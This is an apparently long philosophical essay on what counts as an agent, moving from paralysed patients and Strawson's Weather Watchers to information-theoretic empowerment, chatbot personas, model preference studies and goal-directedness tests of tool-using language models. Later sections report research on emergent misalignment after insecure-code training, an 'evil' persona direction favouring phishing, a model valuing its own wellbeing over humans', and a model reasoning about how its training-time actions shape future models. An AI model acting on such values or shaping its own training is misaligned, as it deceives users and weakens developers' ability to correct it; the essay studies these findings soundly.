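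MacDermott and colleagues exclude her from their definition for the slightly different reason that a completely paralysed person has "no way to choose an action". Dung considers people with locked-in syndrome, who can't move except to communicate with their eyes. One of his dimensions of agency is efficacy, the ability to affect the world without anybody else's mediation. He thinks locked-in people lack efficacy but score high on every other dimension, so their agency is diminished but they are still agents.

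Dung's definition of efficacy combines how much influence a system has with whether that influence depends on others, though the two can vary independently. A locked-in person who gets a window opened by signalling to a nurse with her eyes relies on the nurse in the same way that a manager relies on an assistant to book a flight. She has less influence than the manager because she has few other ways to get things done, not because her influence passes through somebody else.

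### Following instructions in imagination

In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues tested a 23-year-old woman who had been in a vegetative state for five months after a severe brain injury. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* describes how they put her in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood flow in the brain, and asked her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home. Each task increased blood flow in much the same regions as in healthy volunteers.

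Critics suggested that the words "tennis" and "house" might have set off this activity automatically. Owen, Coleman and colleagues (2007) replied in *Response to Comments on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"* that further data ruled this out. The neuroscientist Lionel Naccache, quoted in *The Psychologist*, asked why the woman made no deliberate movements if she was conscious, since the injury had spared the pathways that control movement.

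Monti, Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues (2010), in *Willful modulation of brain activity in disorders of consciousness*, gave similar tasks to 54 patients in Cambridge and Liège. Five of them could change their brain activity on request. One also answered yes-or-no questions by imagining one scene for "yes" and the other for "no". This is better evidence against an automatic response, because the scene the patient had to imagine depended on the answer, not on the words they heard.

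The largest study is *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024). Six centres tested 353 adults using fMRI, scalp electrodes (EEG), or both. At the bedside, 241 patients showed no response to commands, but 60 of them (25%) responded in the scanner or on EEG. This share ranged from 2% to 45% between centres, which had recruited and tested patients differently, so 25% is not a reliable estimate for such patients in general. The fMRI and EEG tests also miss many people, since only 43 (38%) of the 112 patients who visibly responded to commands passed them.

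Perhaps few of these patients were completely paralysed. Of the 60 who passed, 32 already showed some signs of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes. They are still relevant to the paralysed woman because they apparently followed instructions without visibly moving. Bodien and colleagues note that to pass, a patient must understand the instruction, remember it and stay on task for minutes. Passing is more like doing a sum than having a tune stuck in one's head. Some of the instructions were to open and close a hand, so a patient whose brain responded while the hand stayed still may have been trying to move it.

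The philosopher Galen Strawson thinks mental action is much rarer than people suppose. As Seli (2017) explains in *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity*, Strawson holds that we do not intentionally control the results of our thinking, such as judgments and creative ideas, so they are not actions. He counts only acts of will and preparing one's mind to receive thoughts as mental actions. On this view, the patient might not produce the image of a tennis court, which just comes to her, but she can still act by setting herself to imagine one.

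### The Weather Watchers

Strawson also invented creatures worse off than the paralysed woman. The Weather Watchers, from his 1994 book *Mental Reality*, are intelligent beings rooted to the ground. They have thoughts, feelings and desires, and care deeply about the local weather, but their bodies have never been capable of any behaviour.

A Watcher hopes for sun, is delighted when the clouds part, and is miserable when they return. But if desiring something means being disposed to do what one thinks will bring it about, a Watcher cannot want the sun to come out. Strawson concludes that desire is tied to pleasure and displeasure, not to action. In *Wanting and Affect*, Roughley agrees that wanting is not fundamentally a disposition to act, but thinks Strawson gives little argument for linking it to pleasure.

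One reply is that the Watchers have only wishes, not desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes this reply to a related problem, about desires that no action could help satisfy, such as wanting never to have been born. The reply is less convincing for the Watchers, because people can and do move into or out of the sun. A Watcher's attitude to the sun might feel exactly like that of a person about to move her chair out of the shade, and it seems arbitrary to call only the person's attitude a desire.

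The paralysed woman is less of a problem for dispositional accounts. In *Whimsical Desires*, Milligan (2007) agrees with Strawson about the Watchers but thinks that a paralysed person keeps her dispositions and remains an agent, "albeit an incapacitated one". She is frustrated partly because her dispositions no longer lead to actions. Her paralysis masks her desire to have the window open, as foam masks the fragility of a glass.

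Strawson does not allow defenders of the dispositional account to say the same of a Watcher, which would presumably move into the sun if it had legs. He holds that the conditions that trigger a thing's dispositions can't include turning that thing into an agent. Otherwise, as Milligan points out, a pile of the right chemicals would be disposed to applaud after an opera, because it would applaud if someone assembled it into an opera lover.

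But a Watcher is much closer to walking than the chemicals are to applauding. If a surgeon gave it legs and it learned to use them, it would walk into the sun because of a desire it already had. Strawson would say that it previously had only a disposition to acquire a disposition. According to Milligan, *Galen Strawson and the Weather Watchers* (Smith 1998) treats this distinction as a quibble. Milligan thinks it matters, because we judge a man with a murderous disposition differently from one who might acquire it. That is a fair point about character, but the Watcher could start walking without any change in its preferences.

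The story also proves less than it seems to, because by "action" Strawson here means behaviour that others could observe. Milligan contrasts such behaviour with mental arithmetic, which a Watcher might well be able to do. A Watcher that wants sun might search its memory for what the sky looked like before the last clear day. So even if its desires don't dispose it to move, they may dispose it to think about some things and not others, and some of that thinking may be action.

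### Measuring influence in bits

Claims about how much influence someone has can be made exact using empowerment, a measure that Alexander Klyubin and others introduced in 2005. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what its sensors register later. Channel capacity comes from the theory of communication, where it is the most information that a line can reliably carry. Here the agent's actions are the messages sent, and the world is the line:

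Empowerment = max over p(a) of [H(S) − H(S | A)]

A is the action, S is what the agent later observes, and p(a) is the probability that the agent chooses action a. H(S) is the uncertainty about the observation before the action is known, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. Both are in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

Suppose a locked-in patient can look up, down, left or right, and a nurse responds by opening the window, bringing a blanket, turning on the radio or calling a doctor, respectively. If the patient chooses each signal equally often, H(S) is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The signal determines the result, so H(S | A) is 0 and the patient's empowerment is 2 bits. If the nurse leaves the room, no signal has any effect, so H(S) and the patient's empowerment are both 0. If the nurse comes back but has time only to open the window for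 "up" or "down" and turn on the radio for "left" or "right", the patient's empowerment is 1 bit.

Errors reduce the patient's empowerment. If there are two signals and the nurse misreads each one time in ten, H(S | A) is 0.47 bits, and the patient's empowerment is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Longer sequences of signals increase empowerment. Ten signals in a row, each up or down and read without error, allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 messages, or 10 bits. Most calculations assume that the agent fixes the whole sequence in advance, but *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a version in which the agent can watch what happens and adjust along the way.

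*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) calls empowerment a measure of possibility, because it depends on what an agent could do, regardless of what it does. The clockwork mouse has exactly as much empowerment as the adaptive mouse, so a high score is not evidence that a system has a goal.

The number of bits also doesn't reflect how much the results matter. Choosing between four medical treatments gives 2 bits, the same as choosing between four shades of wallpaper. MacDermott and colleagues mention two other measures of influence that reflect this better. Performative power is roughly how far a company could change people's behaviour by changing its algorithm. Power in a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choice, is roughly how well an agent could do on average across many possible goals.

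An agent can also be wrong about its influence. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, the control an agent could really have, from subjective empowerment, the control it believes it has. Someone who wakes up paralysed in the dark and does not know it yet has plenty of subjective empowerment but no objective empowerment.

### Mr Jones's broken sprinkler

All these figures depend on which results we count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this explicit by including in the calculation a "sensor" that selects the parts of the future the agent seeks to control. MacDermott and colleagues likewise treat agency as relative to the variables in a model. If Mr Jones's sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, but he may have plenty of agency in a model that includes his walks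 around the garden.

This makes it harder to see why they exclude the paralysed woman. She has no agency in a model of her limbs and the window. But if the model includes which room of her childhood home she pictures next, she has a choice. If somebody puts her in a scanner and asks her a yes-or-no question, she can also influence what the researchers see on a screen, by up to 1 bit. But it would be strange to say that the scanner turns her into an agent, since she could already picture the rooms.

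Even with a free choice of variables, not everything counts as an agent. A rock doesn't, because no choice of variables makes it adapt to the consequences of what it does. It seems reasonable to call something an agent without qualification if it is one relative to some set of variables that really describes it.

### What kind of influence agency requires

The influence condition is too strong if it requires the agent to actually influence what it is trying to change. A prisoner who pushes against a door without knowing that it is bolted is doing something, even though he cannot open it.

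Influence in normal circumstances is a better candidate. Salge and colleagues distinguish an agent's empowerment in its current state from its average empowerment across the states it might be in, weighted by their probability. If Mr Jones's sprinkler works on nine days out of ten, his empowerment over the grass is 1 bit on those days and 0 on the tenth, or 0.9 bits on average. The average explains why we still count him as an agent on the day the sprinkler breaks, and why a patient is still an agent when an anaesthetist paralyses her with a drug for an hour.

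Requiring only that an agent can normally influence the world still excludes someone whose paralysis is permanent, unless "normal" means normal for human beings. A person paralysed from birth would then be an agent because most other people can move. Like the historical account of the bacterium's goals, this makes her agency depend on facts about others, even though what she does in her own mind seems enough to settle whether she is an agent.

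So the condition should also allow influence inside the mind. Suppose the paralysed woman wants to calm down and finds that picturing a beach helps. One day the beach starts to remind her of the accident, so she pictures a forest instead. She has options, her choice affects how she feels, and she changes what she does when its consequences change, just as Mr Jones does when he gets new grass, except that all of this happens in her mind.

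One reason to be suspicious of this kind of influence comes from the distinction in *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) between controlling observations by changing the world and writing to them directly. A robot that could overwrite its own camera images would have very high empowerment by the usual definition while doing nothing to its surroundings. Overwriting the images would not help if its goal were to clean the floor. But the paralysed woman wants to feel calmer, and changing how she feels achieves that. Influence matters when it affects the thing the agent's preference is about, which may be a lawn or its own state of mind.

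Agency in general, then, requires influence only in the sense that the system's choices would make a difference, at least in normal circumstances, to something it has preferences about. This condition is easy to meet, but it excludes some systems. A Weather Watcher that cannot even direct its own attention, so that thoughts about the weather simply come and go, may want the sun to shine, but it is not an agent because it can't affect the weather or its own thoughts.

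## A chatbot and the question of stable preferences

A Weather Watcher that cannot direct its thoughts has preferences but no influence. A chatbot has influence, because millions of people read what it writes, and it has options, because it could have written something else. It is less clear that it prefers anything. Asked whether it would rather have a parrot or a goldfish, it will name one, but this is not enough to show a preference, since a coin toss could also produce an answer.

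The core of a chatbot is a language model, a large neural network trained on a vast amount of human writing. The network takes some text and gives every token (a word or part of a word) a probability of coming next. A separate step picks one token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan argues that when a model continues "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", it is only generating statistically likely words. If a model answers a question with "parrot" with probability 0.7 and "goldfish" with probability 0.3, someone who asks that question in ten separate conversations will get "parrot" about seven times.

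After this first stage of training, the network continues any text in a plausible way. It might follow a question with an answer, or with more questions, as in an exam paper. To turn it into an assistant, developers typically train it on sample conversations in which an assistant replies helpfully. People or other models then rate its replies, and the developers adjust the network to make highly rated kinds of reply more likely. Some developers also write down the character they want. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its chatbot Claude. The company uses the document in training, but warns that Claude may not always match it.

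The second stage makes a chatbot more like the reinforcement learners that Butlin counts as agents. The rating depends on the whole reply, so an opening word can become more probable because it tends to lead to highly rated replies.

### Network, conversation or character

Suppose Ruth asks a chatbot to check a letter to her landlord, and it criticises the letter honestly. Meanwhile, Sam persuades the same chatbot to play a swindler, and it tells him a string of lies. Before asking whether the chatbot prefers honesty, we need to know which system the question is about:

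- the trained network, which both conversations use
- the computers that run it
- the network as it runs on one conversation, wherever the computing happens, which philosophers call a virtual instance
- the character, which is a helpful assistant for Ruth and a swindler for Sam.

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews the arguments. David Chalmers rejects the network because it is an abstract function that does not change during a conversation, and because it behaves too differently across conversations to have one coherent set of beliefs and desires. The computers are also poor candidates, since a company may process Ruth's first message in New York and her second in Texas, on machines that are also handling other people's conversations. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), Chalmers concludes that we talk to virtual entities bound to the memory of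 a conversation. On his view, Ruth would still be talking to the same entity if the company switched her to a different network halfway through.

Jonathan Birch argues that even within a single conversation, only the transcript and the use of similar networks connect one step to the next, so the lasting conversation partner is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that this overlooks the internal results the network stores as it processes each token, which later steps draw on. Llama 3 70B, a model much smaller than the leading ones, has 80 layers with 8 channels each for passing such results forward. When it has read 100 tokens and is processing the next, it can draw on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 connections to earlier steps.

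Some of these results resemble intentions. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A pattern of activity representing "rabbit" appeared before Claude began the line, and guided the words towards that ending. If the company switched networks after "His hunger", the new network would read the transcript, which doesn't contain the plan, and might end the line with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude, against Chalmers, that such a conversation contains a series of minds. Moving the same network to another computer is less disruptive, because the network recreates almost exactly the same internal results when it rereads the transcript.

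This makes a single conversation a better candidate than Birch allows, but to explain why Ruth's assistant behaves so much like everyone else's, we need the character. Shanahan and others have compared language models to actors who can play many parts, and *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) suggests that a chatbot discussing its own consciousness is playing a character who does so. An actor playing Macbeth says he wants the crown but does not want it. But the actor has other desires offstage, whereas a language model does nothing except produce text for one character or another. Playing some parts also involves doing what the character does. Someone who plays a librarian and finds every book that readers ask for has helped them. So the assistant could be a role and still have preferences, though this does not show that it has them.

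Some of these roles are also more stable than the comparison suggests. Beckmann and Butlin use the word "persona" for a character with a stable profile of beliefs, values and traits, recognisable in different contexts. They describe an experiment in which Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The model then gave violent, deceptive or anti-human answers to half of a set of questions unrelated to code, while versions trained on secure code gave none. Other researchers found a direction in a network's internal activity that corresponded to an "evil" persona. Adding activity along this direction produced the bad behaviour, and subtracting it suppressed the behaviour.

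Another team had three models play 275 roles and recorded the models' internal activity. Four dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles in one model, compared with 8 and 19 dimensions in the other two. In all three, the main dimension ran from roles like librarian and teacher, which are close to the usual assistant, to roles like ghost and demon.

Beckmann and Butlin therefore take two more candidates seriously: the persona within one conversation and the persona across all the conversations that use the same network. Which candidate is better may depend on the state in question. Information about Ruth's landlord appears only in her conversation, but the assistant is ready to criticise bad letters in all its conversations. This choice rarely arises with people, because a person's memories and character are in the same body.

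### Three standards for the same chatbot

An instrumentalist will readily ascribe beliefs and desires to Ruth's assistant. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, describe a similar view, interpretationism, and emphasise that it does not require consciousness or intelligence. If Ruth has told the assistant that her lease ends in June, she can predict that it will object when her letter says July, because it believes the lease ends in June and wants to help her get the letter right. A thermostat's switching rule predicts its behaviour as well as beliefs would, but nobody has such a short rule for the assistant.

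Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman use interpretationism to decide which system has the desires. On this approach, as Beckmann and Butlin explain, one looks for something whose behaviour one can predict well from a fairly simple and coherent set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system too finely. The network as a whole fails this test because it produces both Ruth's assistant and Sam's swindler.

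Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, points out that people converse for reasons, such as wanting to know something, and asks whether chatbots do too. The suggestion that a chatbot only wants to produce likely text has a problem on either reading of "likely". If it means likely in ordinary human writing, the suggestion predicts poorly, because the second stage of training moved the chatbot away from such writing. If it means likely according to the network itself, nearly everything the chatbot writes counts as likely, so the goal explains no more than saying that a mouse wants to make exactly the moves it makes.

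Chalmers leaves open whether these are real beliefs and desires by calling them "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) complains that this approach avoids the interesting problems by leaving out experience. The complaint is reasonable for an account of minds, but it matters less for agency, which may not require experience.

The verdict is less certain on a dispositional account. Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models have robust internal representations, but they leave open whether the models have robust dispositions to act. If the assistant wanted Ruth's letter to succeed, it should resist when she asks for changes that would ruin the letter. It may warn her, but if she says she now wants the letter to fail, it will probably help. This suggests that the assistant is disposed to help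 with whatever she asks, and that the letter's success was always her goal and not its own.

When the assistant plays a swindler for Sam, the role may remove its honesty or only mask it, as loyalty masks the climber's desire to let go. Sam could test this by asking it to drop the role and say which of its claims were false. If it corrects them, its honesty was probably only masked. If it keeps deceiving him about matters outside the story, it has lost the disposition to be honest, at least for that conversation.

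A realist has to examine the model's internal workings. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein argue that language models can form something like beliefs, because some internal representations play the role of beliefs. The information about Ruth's lease is a plausible example, since it persists through the conversation and affects later replies. For desires, Beckmann and Butlin cite a 2026 study by Gilg and others, who found a direction in a model's activity that tracks how much it likes a task. In the usual assistant persona, activity along this direction was high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email, which tricks people into giving away passwords. In the "evil" persona, it was high for the phishing email. Another 2026 study, by Lampinen and others, found that a direction tracking whether the model treats a claim as true also depends on the persona.

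These findings support the realist view that a chatbot has something like desires, but they also suggest that the desires belong to the persona and not to the network. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that language models cannot plausibly have the kinds of intentions that would give their words literal meaning. However, intending to mean something by a word is more demanding than planning to end a line with it, so a model could lack the first kind of intention and still have the second.

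The standards differ most over the chatbot's stated preference for parrots over goldfish. A realist could find a state that ranks parrots above goldfish. A dispositionalist would want that state to affect more than one answer, and an instrumentalist would want the preference to predict more than the chatbot's reply to that one question. Experiments that compare a model's choices across many questions are therefore relevant to all three.

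### Choosing between 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500. The outcomes ranged from "You receive a pet parrot" to AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers labelled the two outcomes A and B, asked the model which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to reply with only a letter. They asked each question several times, with the outcomes in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each one.

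They first looked for cycles, in which a model prefers outcome x to y, y to z, and z to x. Three comparisons can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so a model that chose at random would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. The largest models did so less than 1% of the time.

They then tested whether a single utility function could account for each model's choices. Because models sometimes answer the same question differently, the method treats the utility of an outcome as varying around an average μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then:

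P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For example, suppose three outcomes have average utilities of 1.2, 0.6 and 0, each with a variance of 0.5. The model should choose the first over the second, and the second over the third, with probability Φ(0.6) = 0.73, and the first over the third with probability Φ(1.2) = 0.88. If its choices differ much from these figures, the utilities fit those choices badly. Mazeika and colleagues tested the fitted utilities on comparisons they had set aside, and the predictions were more accurate for larger models.

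Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results. In another test, the researchers wrote 20 scenarios in which either of two starting situations could lead to a good or a bad result, with different chances. Larger models tended to value each starting situation according to the results it was likely to lead to. The pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced the realistic chances with unrealistic ones. This is a little like the belief criterion for rats, since the value a model gives a situation seems to depend on what the model has learned about the situation's consequences.

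It is harder to say whose preferences these are. The researchers sampled the answers independently, so a cycle would usually combine answers from three separate conversations. If each conversation is a different agent, the low rate of cycles shows that many short-lived agents rank outcomes alike, not that any of them has coherent preferences. The result is better evidence about something the conversations share, such as the assistant persona.

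Averaging over the two orders can also hide instability. Suppose a model chooses the parrot 90% of the time when it comes first and 30% when it comes second. The average of 60% looks like a mild preference for the parrot, although the order affects the choice far more than any such preference. A model that always chose the first option would appear indifferent. Mazeika and colleagues average the results because they expect answers to vary with how a question is posed, and they report that larger models are more consistent when the same comparison appears in different forms. The averages may well describe a real tendency, but using them to predict a single answer requires checking how much the order matters.

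Wording can make a larger difference. The fitted utilities implied that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny favouring one country's people when asked directly, and they take the comparisons to reveal values that its direct answers conceal. But both are answers to questions, and it is not obvious why one should reflect the model's real preferences more than the other. A choice that affected what happened to people would be better evidence than either.

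Besides A-or-B choices, the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, and checked whether it named the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models did so more than 60% of the time, far more than chance when there are many paintings. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to predict the fitted utilities from a model's internal activity, and these worked better in larger models. So the rankings carry over to open questions, and the network contains information about them.

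Coherence is still not enough for preference. A shop's price list ranks thousands of goods without a cycle, but it does not prefer any of them. A language model could likewise have learned from human writing which outcomes people consider better, and report that ranking when asked. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of larger models were more alike, and suggest this is because the models learned from much the same text. A ranking learned from others can still be one's own, as when someone is brought up to value honesty. But a preference has to guide behaviour towards what it ranks higher. Saving a painting in a reply is weak evidence of this, and a model that carries out tasks over many steps with tools can provide stronger evidence.

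### Goals that pull in different directions

Agency may require some coherence, even though coherence does not guarantee agency. Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, observes that instrumentalists already require it, because we can predict a system from its goals only if its behaviour forms a fairly coherent pattern. Realists have no such requirement, and might find two internal states that represent different goals and control behaviour at different moments, with nothing reconciling them. Shea therefore argues that realists should also require the system to trade off its goals against one another in a fairly stable way.

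Shea gives the example of eating at a buffet. He wants to eat, but he also wants his friends to think well of him, so he does not gorge himself. If he turned down a second plate to impress them and then ate three more, he would have given up the second plate for nothing. A system that keeps reversing its priorities like this will achieve little, even if it is good at working out how to get what it wants at each moment. Shea adds that the danger grows as a system's ways of choosing become more complex. A thermostat cannot work against itself like this because it has only one set point.

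People are often incoherent, as Shea accepts. They commonly discount hyperbolically, which means that the value they place on a sum of money falls quickly over the first months of waiting and more slowly after that. Suppose a woman values an amount A due in t months at A/(1 + 0.1t). She prefers $1,000 now to $1,080 in a month, because the later sum is worth $982 to her. If both payments are a year further away, they are worth about $455 and $470 to her, so she prefers to wait for the larger one. When the year is up, she will change her mind and take the $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues found that a hyperbolic curve closely fitted GPT-4o's choices about money. Since the woman is plainly an agent, such reversals cannot be evidence that the chatbot isn't one.

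The requirement must therefore be a matter of degree, and Shea treats it as one way in which systems can be more or less like agents. He also asks only that a system have mechanisms that promote unity of purpose, not that they always succeed. The woman, for example, could ask her bank to lock the money away before she changes her mind. Within a conversation, a chatbot has a simpler mechanism, because its earlier replies are part of the text it continues. If it has advised Ruth to be firm and is about to recommend an apology, it can take the earlier advice into account.

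Whether the chatbot needs a mechanism that works across conversations depends on what the agent is. Suppose Ruth's landlord asks the same chatbot to help him reject her request. If the agent is the network, it seems to be working against itself. If each conversation is an agent, two agents are on opposite sides, and each may be coherent. If the agent is the assistant persona, it can serve both people, as an interpreter does, if its goal is to help whoever is asking, but not if it wants Ruth to win.

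The assistant may not be a unified character, though. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In the experiment with insecure code, by contrast, a narrow change in training affected answers about almost everything. Developers therefore cannot assume that a value they have trained in one setting will guide the assistant in another, or that a fault will affect only the setting where it first arose.

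A model's reasoning could also make its goals more stable over time. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its present actions might shape future models through training, and takes this into account when deciding what to do. It seemed to treat the goals it was protecting as the ones its developers intended. A price list does nothing to protect its ranking, so this reasoning is better evidence of a preference than consistent answers are. But it happens only occasionally, and a character the model adopts for one task could reason the same way without having any lasting goal.

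## A language model with tools and the measurement of its goals

To let a language model carry out tasks as well as answer questions, engineers connect it to tools, so that what it writes runs searches, edits files or sends emails. The connection works as a loop. Suppose Ruth asks such a system to find her a flat for under £1,200 a month, within half an hour of her work:

1. The model reads her request and a description of the tools available.
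2. It writes a line that names a tool and an input for it, such as a search for flats under £1,200.
3. An ordinary program recognises the line, runs the search and adds the results to the text.
4. The model reads the longer text and writes another call, perhaps to look up train times from one of the flats.
5. The cycle repeats until the model writes an answer for Ruth instead of a call.

The model keeps nothing from one run to the next. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), continuity comes from the scaffold, meaning the prompts, memory, tools and control program around the model. OpenClaw, a widely used scaffold, keeps even an agent's identity and memory in text files that people can edit. *Autoreflection* (2026) points out that any language model can run on these files, so OpenClaw's users can at any time make the switch of networks that Chalmers discussed.

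By late 2026, systems of this kind regularly complete programming work that would keep an experienced developer busy for at least a day.

### What engineers call an agent

In their standard textbook on artificial intelligence, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define an agent as anything that one can regard as sensing its surroundings and acting on them, so a thermostat qualifies. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) describes the basic sense of the word even more broadly: "anything that does anything is an agent". In the textbook tradition, an *intelligent* agent must also act effectively towards goals.

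Once companies began to sell "AI agents", several authors tried to narrow the term. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) requires an agent, at minimum, to have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment, pursue goals that adapt to circumstances, and keep track of its state across interactions. These requirements exclude thermostats and basic chatbots. But the third seems too strict, because a man who can no longer form new memories still acts when he makes a cup of tea.

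*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) also requires persistence and goals, and adds that an agent works in an open environment and decides for itself when to act. Ruth's system fails that last condition if it only responds to her requests. If she sets a timer that starts it every morning to look for new listings, she is still deciding when it acts, whereas the model makes that decision if it sets the timer itself. But a firefighter who waits for the alarm is still acting when she puts out the fire, so it is hard to see why a difference in how much a system decides should settle whether it acts at all.

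Opinions on whether language models are agents have also changed with the technology. Van Lier (2024) argued in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* that an agent's history, abilities and environment must always influence its actions and goals, and concluded that the language models of the time were not yet agents. He suggested combining them with an architecture for simulated characters and with modules from a system for scientific research. Scaffolds now routinely supply a history and abilities.

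*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats agency as a matter of degree and observes that even a model not trained as an assistant can behave in a goal-directed way. If the scaffold puts the goal into the model's input at every step, the model will write roughly what a person with that goal would write. Researchers can then measure how hard the system tries to reach the goal.

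### Effort and ability

A system may fail at a task because it lacks the necessary skill or because it does not use the skill it has. The MEG score does not distinguish between these causes. A mouse that heads for the cheese with probability 0.8 gets the same score whether it has poor eyesight or only a moderate desire for cheese.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated the two by testing how well a model does each part of a task on its own, and then checking whether it does as well when the parts belong to something larger. Their measure is:

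GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the model's average result on the whole task, and R₀ is the average result of acting at random. R* is the result the model would get if it made full use of its abilities, which is estimated by simulation from its performance on the parts of the task. A score of 1 means the model used its abilities fully, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower out of two blocks. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error, typically about 10% of the height. Suppose there are three blocks, 7, 8 and 9 cm high. Two blocks chosen at random make a tower of 16 cm on average, and the best pair makes one of 17 cm. When the model's only task is to estimate one block's height, it measures the block ten times and is very accurate, so R* is almost exactly 17. In the tower task, it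 measures each block only once, so it picks the wrong pair about one time in five and its towers average about 16.8 cm. Its score is (16.8 − 16)/(17 − 16) = 0.8.

A less capable model might estimate heights badly even when that is its only task, so its R* is only 16.5 cm. If its towers average 16.5 cm, it scores 1, even though they are shorter than the first model's.

Everitt and colleagues ran four such tasks in March and April 2025 on eight models, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Developers have since released far stronger models. Most of the eight fell short of full goal-directedness, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking more. GPT-4o was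 nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement, but it did no better than other models when it had to work out the arrangement first. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

The models came out in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly general about each model. A model could still score low because it did not see how the parts fitted together, rather than because it lacked effort. However, Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right approach.

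A low score may also mean that a model has another goal. Developers often train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, and a model that measures each block only once may be pursuing that goal instead. A plumber who rushes a job to get to his next customer is still an agent. The score therefore shows how far a model pursues the goal in its instructions, but not what other goals it pursues.

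### A useless key

Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera proposed a classifier for goal-directedness in 2024. Like the score for block-building, it relied on behaviour alone, which cannot always reveal a system's goals. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) also examined what happens inside the model. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, to reach a goal square in a grid one move at a time. The model could see the whole grid as text.

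The model made the best available move every time in open grids, but only about two-thirds of the time in mazes without loops. The researchers then reflected the grids, rotated them, or swapped the start and the goal, and found no significant change in any of their measures. A program that tended to move up and to the right would have done much worse on a rotated grid, as the clockwork mouse does when the cheese is moved.

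They also put a locked door across the route, with a key elsewhere in the grid. The model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key. When there were two equally short routes and the key lay on one of them, the model picked it up in 67% of runs.

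Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned from its training text that keys usually help in games. If so, the detour resembles a habit. The model might instead have a weak second goal of collecting keys. An experimenter could tell the model that it now loses points for collecting keys, a test similar to the one Adams and Dickinson used with rats. If the model went on collecting them just as often, habit would be the better explanation.

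### What a probe can show

To find out what the model represents, Arghal and colleagues trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal activity. These probes predicted whether each square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. In 11-by-11 grids, the best probe classified 76% of squares correctly. It recovered few details of the walls, but its predicted goal position was on average less than two steps from the true one, even in the largest grids.

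The researchers then asked whether the model's mistakes made sense given this blurred map. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right if the recovered map had been accurate. This is some evidence that the model was heading for the goal but was mistaken about where things were. However, there are only four possible moves, and often two are equally good, so some of the matches must be luck. The recovered map also predicted slightly fewer of the model's moves than the real grid did, about 83% compared with 87%, when it should have predicted more if the model were following it. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to reducing the blurred map to one exact position for the agent and one for the goal.

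Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the next move right 42% of the time using the network's activity from before the model had written out any reasoning, and 66% of the time using activity from afterwards, compared with 25% by guessing. It got all of the first five moves right in about 7% of cases, compared with 0.1% by guessing. So the network contained some information about the model's moves several steps ahead.

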